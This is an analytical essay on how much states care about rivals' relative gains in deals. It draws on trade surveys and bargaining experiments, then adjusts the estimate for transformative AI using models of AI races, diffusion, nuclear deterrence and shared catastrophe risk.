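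Other respondents read about a proposal to limit imports, which would benefit Americans and hurt the foreigners. Here the additional sentence said that the foreigners would lose significantly more than Americans would gain. Everyone rated the proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favor).

| Proposal | Partner | Average support without the additional sentence | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
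| Remove limits (both gain) | China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits (both gain) | Country X | 4.88 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits (partner loses) | China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits (partner loses) | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

When both countries gained, support fell if respondents learned that China would gain more, and the drop was unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The drop for Country X was smaller and might be due to chance. Average support for the unequal deal with China was still above 3, the middle of the scale, which suggests that the typical respondent disliked the gap but was willing to accept it.

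Threat probably matters here, but the experiment does not establish that a rival raises *k*. The effect was more than twice as large for China, a difference of 0.42 points. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives about a one in ten chance of a difference this large if the partner's identity did not influence the effect.

Yeung and Quek found more concern about relative gains among people who agreed that everyone should support their country even when it is wrong, especially when the partner was China. Foreign-policy hawks and Republicans showed a similar pattern. A country's *k* could therefore change at an election.

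These results can't be turned into a value of *k*, because we don't know how much greater respondents took "significantly greater" to mean. The share who favored removing limits on China fell by about 11 percentage points when they learned that China would gain more. If they took the phrase to mean twice as great, then under Grieco's formula only people with a *k* above 1 should have turned against the deal. If they took it to mean ten times as great, anyone with a *k* above 0.11 should have done so. The same drop could therefore come from a few people who are extremely sensitive to relative gains or from a few who are only slightly sensitive.

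The experiment also fits poorly with Powell's account, in which states worry about gaps when a war would do the leader little harm. A war between China and the United States could be ruinous for both, and respondents read nothing about weapons. Most of them were probably reacting to something other than the risk of attack.

### When the partner loses

Taken literally, Grieco's formula implies that a bigger lead is better, so support for import limits should have risen when respondents read that foreigners would lose more than Americans gained. Support fell instead, even when the foreigners were Chinese. The defensive version, which counts only unfavourable gaps, comes closer because it predicts no change, but it doesn't predict the fall. Yeung and Quek attribute the fall to *other-regarding preferences*, meaning that people care how others fare for the others' own sake.

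An earlier experiment by Mutz and Kim, in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), had a stronger sample. They questioned 3,170 Americans from a nationally representative panel in October 2013, then presented trade policies to 2,350 of them in December. The delay made the first questions less likely to influence the later answers. Each policy had a stated effect on jobs in the United States and in the partner country.

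Mutz and Kim tested separately for two attitudes that both look like national selfishness. *Compatriotism* is caring more about people in one's own country than about foreigners. They tested for it by holding the total number of jobs gained constant and changing which country gained and which lost. *Intergroup competition* is wanting one's own country to do better than others. They tested for it by holding the American gain constant and changing whether the partner country also gained.

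Americans clearly preferred policies that helped Americans, especially if they thought Americans were superior to other people. The evidence on competition was more mixed. Yeung and Quek found that overall support did not depend on whether the trading partner gained or lost jobs. But people who saw trade as a contest for a fixed number of jobs liked a policy less when the partner gained too, as did those who scored high on *social dominance orientation*, a preference for some groups ranking above others.

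Yeung and Quek give a reason to be cautious about concluding that most Americans have a *k* of zero. A policy that eliminates jobs in the partner country puts the United States further ahead, but it also harms people. If some respondents welcomed the lead and others disliked the harm, the two reactions could have cancelled out.

Psychologists call the extreme form of intergroup competition "Vladimir's choice", after an Eastern European folk tale that Mutz and Kim recount. God offers the peasant Vladimir any wish, on condition that his neighbor Ivan gets twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. If each eye is worth one unit, Vladimir loses 1 and Ivan loses 2, so the literal formula gives Vladimir a utility of *k* − 1. He prefers this to no wish if his *k* is above 1. Under the defensive version, no value of *k* would make him prefer it, so a choice like his is a sign of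 a lead-seeker.

People can behave a little like Vladimir without any threat. In *How Much is One American Worth*, Mutz and Lee describe a classic experiment by the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues, in which people belonged to groups with no real meaning. They could give their own group the largest possible benefit and the other group the same, or give their own group less but leave it ahead. They typically chose to be ahead. Neither group could attack the other, so neither Grieco's defensive motive nor Powell's model explains the choice.

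Mutz and Lee wanted to learn how many foreign jobs people would count as equal to one job at home. They surveyed representative samples in the United States and Canada, expecting Americans to be less generous because they are more enthusiastic about competition. For Canadians, a gain of roughly ten foreign jobs offset the loss of one Canadian job, according to Political Science Now's *In New APSR Article Political Scientists Ask How Much Is One American Worth*. Americans preferred a policy that created one American job and eliminated 1,000 foreign jobs to a policy that eliminated one American job and created 1,000 foreign jobs.

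The American answer may reflect indifference to foreigners rather than concern for relative gains. A person who values a foreign job at a tenth of a job at home, as the Canadians did on average, has a *k* of about −0.09 in Grieco's formula. The American answer is consistent with any *k* above about −0.001, including both zero and 10. (Both conversions are illustrations.) Someone with a *k* of zero, who ignores foreigners, would make the American choice and would also accept an AI deal that left a rival far ahead.

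### Fairness and proportion

The offer to A closely resembles the *ultimatum game*, a standard laboratory experiment. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often reject small shares. Most players are strangers who will never meet again, so they have no reason to fear what the proposer will do with the money. They seem to reject small shares because they find them unfair.

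Fairness could explain much of the evidence for relative-gains concern. Kertzer and Rathbun's *Fair is Fair* (2015) starts from the finding that people differ in how much they value fairness and reciprocity, and applies it to international bargaining. It combines a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on Anglo-French and Franco-German diplomacy between the world wars. The archival evidence makes the study more relevant to states, though a few diplomatic relationships from one period can't show how common the fairness motive is.

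Rousseau also found that some people aimed for equality rather than for the largest lead. Others compared gains when both sides stood to gain but considered only their own result when they stood to lose. If governments do the same, the no-deal outcome could change *k*. A state that expects to stay at 50 without a deal might resent B's 700, while one that expects to fall to 20 might care mostly about avoiding that loss.

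A state that wants fairness and a state that fears attack may both insist on nearly half, so their refusals can produce the same estimate of *k*. That estimate will be a poor guide to other deals, though. Dividing medicines instead of computing power might remove the fear of attack, but it would not make an unfair division fair. Lowering *k* for a harmless good may therefore be a mistake if the earlier refusals were about justice.

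Another difficulty is how people compare amounts. *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics* (Mulford and Berejikian, 2002) reports two prisoner's dilemma experiments in which the ratios between payoffs affected cooperation as much as the absolute differences did. Raising a payoff from 1 to 3 triples it, while raising it from 101 to 103 adds the same two units but increases it by only about 2%.

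This bears on whether to compare differences or logarithmic gains, which are based on ratios. If people respond to both, A's refusal threshold may lie between 0.625 and 2.11, the values the two measures give. But players in a laboratory game divide small sums, so their behavior is weak evidence about responses to a tenfold rise in national wealth.

### From survey answers to government decisions

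The average answer in a survey is not a reliable estimate of a government's *k*. Respondents lose nothing by rejecting an imaginary deal, while a leader who rejects a real one gives up the money and has to deal with the rival's response. Leaders also have intelligence reports and military advisers, which could make them more or less worried about a gap than the public is.

The answers are still relevant to a democratic government that needs voters to accept its agreements, because a fall of 11 points would reduce 55% support for an agreement to 44%. Mutz and Lee note that most studies find little evidence of self-interest in opinions on trade, and that people respond strongly to what they think trade does to their country. In this respect, they are answering a question close to the one a government faces.

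Whether support falls may depend on what politicians emphasise. Yeung and Quek produced their effect by adding a sentence about who gained more, and an opposition leader could do the same in a speech. American politicians from both parties already talk this way. During his 2020 campaign, Joe Biden promised a plan to use tariffs "to win". A government that wants an unequal deal could try to emphasise its own country's gain, but it would struggle to hide the other side's 700.

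*Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) used experiments to study how concern about relative status affects the judgment of political and military leaders. Grieco's argument does not rest on status, though. Such experiments can show whether leaders share a way of thinking with ordinary people, but not how much wealth their governments would give up to stop a rival gaining more.

A more serious limitation is that all the surveys described here questioned Americans or Canadians. If A is China, they may help to predict how Americans would react to a Chinese counter-offer, but they are of little help in predicting what Chinese leaders would accept. The survey about China is also from 2018, four years before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips there, and American attitudes may have changed since then.

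### Choose a low, middle and high *k*

An analyst who needs a number can use the evidence to choose a range and then check whether the prediction changes within it.

1. Define the two states, the type of good and the period. Estimate what each state would gain compared with its no-deal outcome, including any industry that the deal would destroy.
2. Collect past deals between the same two states over similar goods. If a state signed a deal that favored its partner, V/(W − V) is an upper limit on its *k*. If it refused one, the same expression is a lower limit, provided that the refusal has no better explanation.
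3. If there are too few such deals, ask people who know the government how many times its own gain it would let the partner have. If they say three times, *k* is 1/(3 − 1), or 0.5. This is easier to answer than a direct question about *k*.
4. Move towards the high end of the range if the partner can quickly put its gains to military use, if it is the state's only serious rival, or if the state is in decline. Move towards the low end if the opposite is true.
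5. Work out the state's answer at all three values, comparing differences first and then logarithmic gains.

The following values are a reasonable starting point for a pair of states with no useful record. They are judgments, and no study has measured them. The last column assumes that the whole 300/700 offer consists of that type of good and that A compares differences.

| Partner and type of good | Low | Middle | High | A's answer to the offer |
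|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, consumer goods | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Accepts at all three values |
| Ally, goods with early military use | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | Refuses only at the high value |
| Rival, consumer goods | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | Refuses only at the high value |
| Rival, goods with early military use | 0.25 | 1 | 5 | Accepts only at the low value |

The zeros reflect how often states have traded with enemies and how little the partner's gain mattered to Mutz and Kim's full sample. The high value for consumer goods from an ally allows for disputes like those over the Tokyo Round codes, though a *k* of 0.5 still lets the partner gain three times as much as the state itself. The last row has the highest values because the American embargo on Japan and the pattern of wartime trade both suggest that military usefulness matters. Almost no evidence supports the difference between 1 and 5 in that row.

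Past deals can improve these values considerably. Suppose A signed a farm agreement that gave it 4 units and B 10, and later refused a machine-tool agreement that would have given it 6 and B 9. Its *k* was then at most 0.67 for food and, if nothing else explains the refusal, at least 2 for machine tools. If the new offer were medicines, which like food are hard to turn into weapons, A would probably accept 300, since it would refuse only if its *k* were above 0.625. If the offer were industrial robots, A would want at least 360.

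Without such a record, the range is often too wide to predict the answer. In the last row of the table, A's minimum gain is 150 at the low value, 300 at the middle one and 409 at the high one, so A would accept the offer of 250 only at the low value. If A compares logarithmic gains instead, it refuses only at the high value. An analyst could therefore apply the procedure correctly and still not know whether A would sign. The spread from 150 to 409 is more than a quarter of the deal's total gain, so B has good reason to look for a past agreement that narrows it before making an offer.

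## Adjust the estimate for transformative AI

The values of *k* suggested so far are based on trade codes, embargoes, wartime commerce and surveys. None of these involved *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI could raise a government's concern about a rival's gains far above the historical range, mainly by giving the leader a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival without unbearable losses. It could also reduce that concern, because some of the dangers of advanced AI would fall on both sides.

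### How fast wealth turns into force

Grieco expected *k* to rise when a partner can easily turn its gains into military capability. With most goods this takes time. A government that wants a car industry to build tanks has to retool the factories, and its neighbours can watch it happen. AI may shorten the delay. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls AI dual-use by definition, because it is the ability to solve a very wide range of problems with software. The same data centre could be used to design drugs one week and plan cyberattacks the next. Brundage doubts that outsiders could distinguish these uses from visible signs alone, though he sees some promise in combining checks on hardware with checks on software.

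The calculations for A and B in this section are illustrative. Suppose A holds 300 and B holds 700, and each spends 5% on arms, which gives A 15 units of force and B 35. If B raises its military spending to 40% of its economy and A notices at once and does the same, A has 120 units against B's 280, the same ratio as before. If A notices only when B has finished, it has 15 against 280. With decisiveness (*m*) at 2, B's chance of winning is 84% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Splitting the wealth evenly would hardly help A, since a hidden switch would still give B a 98% chance. For anything that runs on computers, A may therefore care more about how soon it would notice a switch than about its share of the wealth.

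There are also reasons to expect a longer delay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) repeats the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says that other states could probably keep rough military parity if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the industrial revolution did.

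Katzke and Futerman also expect a project to build *superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, to look quite different from civilian AI and to be separate from the economy. That would make it easier to monitor. They and Brundage could both be right, because inspectors might spot a single giant training project and still not know what a country was doing with thousands of ordinary data centres. B's 700 would presumably depend mostly on those ordinary data centres.

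### Whether a lead feeds on itself

B's lead could also widen because AI does the research that produces better AI. Rendall and colleagues describe this feedback in AI software, chip quality and chip production capacity. They think the industry is arguably in the early stages already, because coding agents (AI systems that write and test software) now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

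The use of coding agents is good evidence that AI helps with AI research, but it doesn't establish that the feedback can sustain itself. Progress continues without limit only if each round of improvement produces another at least as large. Suppose an advance of 10 units makes researchers productive enough to find another 5, which leads to another 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 20. If each round instead yields nine tenths of the last, the total approaches 100.

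Heavy use of coding agents is compatible with any of these. A company could have AI write most of its code and still find that progress depended on chips, slow experiments and people's judgement about what to try. Even Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger very seriously, claim no more than early stages, so an analyst in 2026 should treat a self-sustaining loop as unproven. A weaker loop still matters to A, because in these examples it doubles B's initial advance or multiplies it by ten.

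### Could B outgrow everyone else?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether such feedback could let the country that leads in AI produce over 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the essay speculative and tentative.

When all countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson expects this to end once AI can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then spend its output on creating more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would become *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed growth up significantly. His charts use the curve

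Y(*t*) = Y₀/(1 − *h*Y₀*t*)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and *h* sets the pace. (Davidson writes *k* for *h*, but it has nothing to do with Grieco's coefficient.) An economy on this curve grows at a rate of *h* times its size, so the larger of two economies always grows faster. If A and B start with outputs of 300 and 700, and *h* is such that B at first grows by 10% a year, the results are:

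| Years | A's output | B's output | B's output divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 382 | 1,400 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 457 | 3,500 | 7.7 |
| 9 | 488 | 7,000 | 14 |
| 9.9 | 521 | 70,000 | 134 |

The formula gives B infinite output in year ten, so growth would have to slow before then, but B could already have more than 99% of the total by that point. A never becomes poorer, and its output rises by almost three quarters. But a government that believed this forecast would act as though its *k* were very large, because even a slight lead for B would eventually become overwhelming. It could still accept an even split, since equal economies would grow at the same pace.

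Davidson then tests the argument against several objections. One is that countries trade, so the relevant unit may be a whole trading bloc. With unrestricted trade, A and B would grow together as an economy of 1,000, at 14.3% a year, and their ratio would stay at seven to three. If B stopped trading with A, B's growth would fall to 10% and A's to 4.3%. B would grow more slowly than with trade, but its lead over A would start to widen.

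A country can do this to the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A share of a quarter can't grow eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

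Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover much of what that company knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. He thinks the leading country might accept this if its economy was doubling every year or even every week, because it would recover quickly. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate terms that let it pull ahead.

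Davidson also considers whether fear of setting a precedent would stop a bloc from outgrowing the others. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and everyone can foresee this. He doubts that this fear would stop a single country, whose government can keep its regions together, or a bloc with a strong common ideology.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim new resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system's energy would keep its lead even after others caught up in technology. Davidson leaves open whether such a country could claim more than its proportionate share.

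He deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, which limits what we can infer about A from the essay. If A expected the ratio to reach 134 to 1, it would have good reason to act while the ratio was still 2.3 to 1.

### Copying, and what a lag costs

Davidson is troubled most by the objection that followers can copy. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century by adopting technologies others had already developed. One of his AI examples is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers copied American training techniques and improved on them. He thinks OpenAI made similar systems much easier to reproduce just by announcing its o1 model with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. The cheap, near-frontier Chinese models that Rhodium Group described in 2026 suggest that following is still much easier than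 leading.

Theft also helps rival states keep up. Brundage reports in the Perry World House volume that experts at RAND, an American research organisation, found the leading AI companies were years away from being able to defend reliably against sophisticated state attackers. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by their supply of computing power.

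Davidson expects wide diffusion mainly because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI could teach German workers to build robots with German machines, and Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. Competing AI companies would be eager to sell this service. Davidson concludes in the Forethought essay that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their controls on chip exports.

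A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to stop once AI does the research, because no human would know the important secrets and rivals would have nobody to bribe. The commenter thinks a lead of years would definitely be enough to outgrow the world, and that a lead of months might be, if nobody attacked the leader or imposed a very strong embargo. The argument depends on the AI systems keeping secrets reliably, but it is a reason not to assume that past rates of leakage will continue.

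Even if A keeps copying at its present speed, a fixed delay costs more as progress accelerates. The gap in capability is

B's capability / A's capability = 2^(lag/doubling time)

If A is always four months behind, the ratio depends on how fast capability is doubling:

| Capability doubles every | B's capability divided by A's | Lag that would keep the ratio at 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | 4 months |
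| 6 months | 1.59 | 2 months |
| 3 months | 2.52 | 1 month |
| 1 month | 16 | 10 days |

If A is four months behind B and capability doubles every year, B is 1.26 times as capable as A, which is a modest lead. If capability doubles every month, the same lag makes B sixteen times as capable. To hold the ratio at 1.26, A would have to copy B's advances twelve times faster. AI might help it do so, but A would also need chips and electricity, which take time to supply.

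The lag between published models can also understate the true lag. Suppose B's best internal models are three months ahead of those it releases, while A releases everything it has. A's true lag is then seven months. With doubling every three months, the ratio is 5.0 instead of 2.5, and with monthly doubling it is 128 instead of 16.

Nobody knows how a sixteenfold lead in AI capability would affect the chance of winning a war. The lead could also be brief. If monthly doubling stopped after half a year because chips ran out, A would catch up four months later. A's concern should then depend on what B could do in those four months. B might have time to cripple A's power grid or, if AI makes it possible, disable A's nuclear forces, but probably not to occupy a large country.

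### Whether nuclear deterrence survives

Powell's model implies that two states should worry less about an unequal split when both have secure nuclear forces. A lead in AI would change this only if it removed the weaker side's ability to retaliate.

Fearon thinks that is unlikely. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he argues that invading a country would remain dangerous as long as the country could destroy even a few of the invader's cities, however good the invader's drones were. If AI could hack into a nuclear command system, he says, a state could disconnect that system from every outside network. If AI made a perfect missile shield possible, which he doubts, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. He has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who run its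 weapons, but he suspects that the world would then have at least five worse problems than nuclear weapons.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose A has 100 warheads and B has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To reduce this to 5%, B would need a 99.95% chance of stopping each warhead. If A then doubled its arsenal, B would need 99.97%.

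But the outcomes might not be independent. An attack on the command system could disable all the warheads at once, so A's safety may depend more on keeping that system disconnected than on how many warheads A has.

Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. They cite Fearon's view as a counterpoint, but note that even an unjustified worry about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Brundage adds that the superpowers had years to develop the ideas and habits that kept the Cold War fairly stable, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Fearon accepts that if AI weakened existing nuclear forces, states would probably build more weapons to restore deterrence, and that this would be costly and dangerous.

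A state might also strike before its rival finishes building a system that could disarm it. Katzke and Futerman think such a state might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that a limited attack would avoid a nuclear reply. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war, especially because of the commitment problem. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives two practical reasons to doubt the threat. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would have an obvious threshold for when to attack.

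Fearon's case seems the stronger one for large, well-hidden nuclear forces, which is a reason to lower *k* for a rival that has them. The case doesn't apply to a state without nuclear weapons, and it covers only conquest and coercion over vital interests. Even with nuclear weapons, A could worry that B would cut off its energy or force it to accept worse terms of trade. If secure deterrence lowered A's *k* for computing power from 5 to 1, an A that compared differences would still refuse a gain of 250 against B's 650.

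### A danger that both sides share

An uncontrollable AI system might harm the country that built it as badly as it harms that country's rivals. Katzke and Futerman use this possibility to criticise the case for an American race to superintelligence. They start from that case's assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

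They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it. A system able to defeat a superpower's military would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own country's democracy.

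If these dangers are large enough, the states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so each will hold back if it trusts the other to. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is at least one in nine likely to do the same.

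Relative concern makes this harder. If a state subtracts *r* times its rival's payoff from its own, as in Snidal's model, the required chance rises to one in three at *r* = 0.5. Above *r* = 0.8, the state races whatever it expects. The shared danger also counts for less, because a disaster that takes 100 from each side's payoff lowers a state's score by only 100(1 − *r*), or 10 at *r* = 0.9. Taken literally, the model implies that a state that cared only about position wouldn't mind a disaster that destroyed both sides equally. Realists think states guard their position to survive, so an analyst should count destruction separately from ordinary losses.

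Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a shared danger may not be enough to bring about cooperation. In their example, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it will build superintelligence. Verification could change that decision by reducing the estimated chance that China will build it to below 10%. Their conclusion that cooperation is achievable therefore depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

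### When pausing pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), sets out how great the shared danger would have to be. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safer. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the *winner's advantage*. A safe loss is therefore as good as a safe win when W = 0, and worth nothing when W = 1. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm of C, which can be greater than 1. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts.

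For each state, they calculate how high C must be for it to pause if its rival pauses, and how high for it to pause even if its rival races. This gives four strategic situations:

- **Preemption:** both race, because they fear the rival's victory more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** each will pause if the other does, but both may end up racing.
- **Safe harmony:** both pause.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

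Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following thresholds. The frontrunner in the last row has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Case | Both race if C is below | Between the thresholds | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level rivals, W = 1 | 1.59 | Trust | 8.86 |
| Level rivals, W = 0.7 | 0.81 | Trust | 5.91 |
| Level rivals, W = 1, greater technological uncertainty | 0.76 | Trust | 2.16 |
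| Clear frontrunner, W = 1 | 1.35 | Subversion | 3.56 |

When the winner's advantage is smaller, rivals can agree to pause at a lower level of danger. If the loser of the race could count on gaining 250 when the winner gained 650, W would be about 0.62. Evenly matched rivals could then agree to pause once C passed 0.59, instead of 1.59. So even a share well below half could reduce the pressure to race, if the loser trusted that it would receive it.

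Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see C as high. They point to public letters from researchers, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of concern, but a government can found an institute without being ready to give up a lead. President Trump, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he thinks W is close to 1. Rendall and colleagues also think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

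The result depends on both states facing the same C. Suppose two evenly matched rivals believe W is 1, but one puts C at 3 and the other at 1. The second will race whatever the first does, and the first will race in response. In the model, each state also chooses only once, and the contest ends when either succeeds. A real government could pause for a year, look at what its rival had done, and change its mind.

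### When rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for such responses. Their players are two profit-maximising firms, though a footnote suggests that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. At each moment, a firm's profit is

exp(α*x* − β*y*)

where *x* is its own capability and *y* is its rival's. α measures how much a firm's own progress helps it, and β measures how much its rival's progress hurts it. α is the larger of the two. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and preparedness, rises at a steady speed *g*. Each firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, and *g* lies between the two. When the more capable firm passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

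The exponent equals (α − β)*x* − β(*y* − *x*), so it works like Grieco's formula with *k* = β/(α − β). When α is 2 and β is 1, as in several of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *k* is 1.

They summarise the danger as an *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these values, either can happen. (These results concern strategies that depend only on the current state of the contest.)

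With α at 2 and *g* at 0.5, raising β from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the equivalent *k* from 0.33 to 3. The lower threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.25, while the upper one stays at 1. Firms that suffer more from each other's progress can therefore sustain restraint at a lower level of danger, because they gain less when both race and so have more to gain when both slow down.

The two rivals may still fail to slow down, because between the thresholds neither gains by slowing down alone if it expects the other to keep racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while a leader that keeps racing earns 0.3448.

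Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival sees it and responds. When the danger is moderate, firms can pace themselves only if they reveal their internal progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could help. They wrote the paper in September 2026, soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development to let safety research catch up.

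The two models seem to disagree about relative concern, since a larger W encourages racing while a larger β can make restraint easier. They differ because losing is permanent in Roussel and colleagues' model, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that falls behind earns less but can always race in reply, and the threat of that reply discourages cheating. A state that expected its rival's lead to become decisive couldn't rely on this threat, because it might no longer be able to carry it out.

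### Signs to watch

An analyst should raise A's *k* above the usual starting values if B's lead could become decisive before A had time to respond. A rapidly growing lead is less alarming if A can see it early, copy most of it and still defend itself. These signs would help to distinguish the two situations:

| Condition | Signs that should raise *k* | Signs that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning wealth into force | B's military uses the same models and data centres as its economy, and outsiders can't check how | New AI still takes years to reach B's armed forces in useful quantities |
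| Research feedback | Each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last, even when spending on people and chips stays level | AI does more of the work, but progress still depends on more people and chips |
| Diffusion | A's lag shrinks more slowly than the doubling time, or B withholds its best models | A's lag shrinks at least as fast as the doubling time |
| Nuclear deterrence | B learns to track A's submarines and mobile launchers, or breaks into A's command system | A's forces remain hidden and its command system stays disconnected |
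| Shared danger | Leaders say that whoever is first will win everything | Both governments fear losing control and allow checks on unreleased models |

How much each sign matters depends on the others. If A's nuclear forces are secure, even strong research feedback is more likely to threaten its influence and trade than its survival. But if B can disable A's command system, even a short lag could put A's survival at risk. In that case, the high value of 5 for a rival's goods with early military use may be too low, and A may refuse however much money it is offered.

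In 2026, copying still appears to work, nobody has demonstrated a self-sustaining research loop, and there is no clear sign that AI has broken nuclear deterrence. These are reasons to keep the middle value of 1 for now. With that value, A needs a gain of at least 300. An agreement meant to last for decades needs a wider range, because the estimate could become outdated quickly. If the doubling time fell from twelve months to three, the disadvantage of a government that stayed four months behind would grow from a factor of 1.26 to 2.52.

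## Tell a relative-gains refusal from other refusals

A state with a *k* of zero could also refuse the offer of 300, so A's refusal doesn't prove that its *k* is above 0.625. A might doubt that B will deliver, or fear one item in B's share, such as computers that could guide missiles. It might not want to rely on B for energy, or it might be protecting its own manufacturers. It might also want the deal and be holding out for more. B needs to know why A refused, because a bigger share won't persuade A if it doesn't trust B, and inspections won't help if A objects to the gap between their gains.

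### Change one part of the offer

The most direct way to find out is to change one feature of the offer, hold everything else constant and see whether A's answer changes. (The figures for A and B are again illustrations.)

Suppose the deal would leave A 250 better off if B delivers, but 100 worse off if B takes A's concessions and gives nothing back. With a *k* of zero, A should sign if it thinks B is more than 29% likely to deliver (100/350). Inspectors or payment in advance could raise A's estimate above that level. A state with a *k* of 1 would refuse even if delivery were certain.

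The same method works for the other reasons:

| Possible reason | What B changes | If this is A's reason | If A objects to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of cheating | Pays in advance or admits inspectors | A accepts | A still refuses |
| One military use | Swaps the item for harmless goods of equal value | A accepts | A still refuses |
| Dependence on B | Lets A store supplies or buy from others | A accepts | A still refuses |
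| Harm to A's firms | Directs part of A's share to those firms | A accepts | A still refuses |
| Hope of better terms | Raises A's gain while the gap widens | A accepts | A still refuses |
| The gap itself | Narrows the gap without raising A's gain | (this is the reason) | A accepts |

Holding out for better terms is the hardest reason to detect, because a state that wants more also has a motive to complain about the gap. B can use two offers to tell the difference. The first increases the total so that A gains 350 and B gains 850. A state that only wanted more for itself gets another 100. But at a *k* of 1, this offer is worth −150 to A, the same as the original, so a state that minds the gap still refuses. The second offer keeps A's gain at 250, but B gives 300 of its 650 to countries that A doesn't fear. A state holding out for more gets nothing extra. But the gap falls to 100, so a state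 with a *k* of 1 now values the deal at 250 − 100, or 150, and signs.

A state that found the original split unfair might also accept the narrower one. The partner's identity can help distinguish this motive from concern about relative gains. A sense of fairness should make A refuse the same split from a friend, whereas concern about relative gains should make A more willing to accept it, because its *k* should be lower for a friend.

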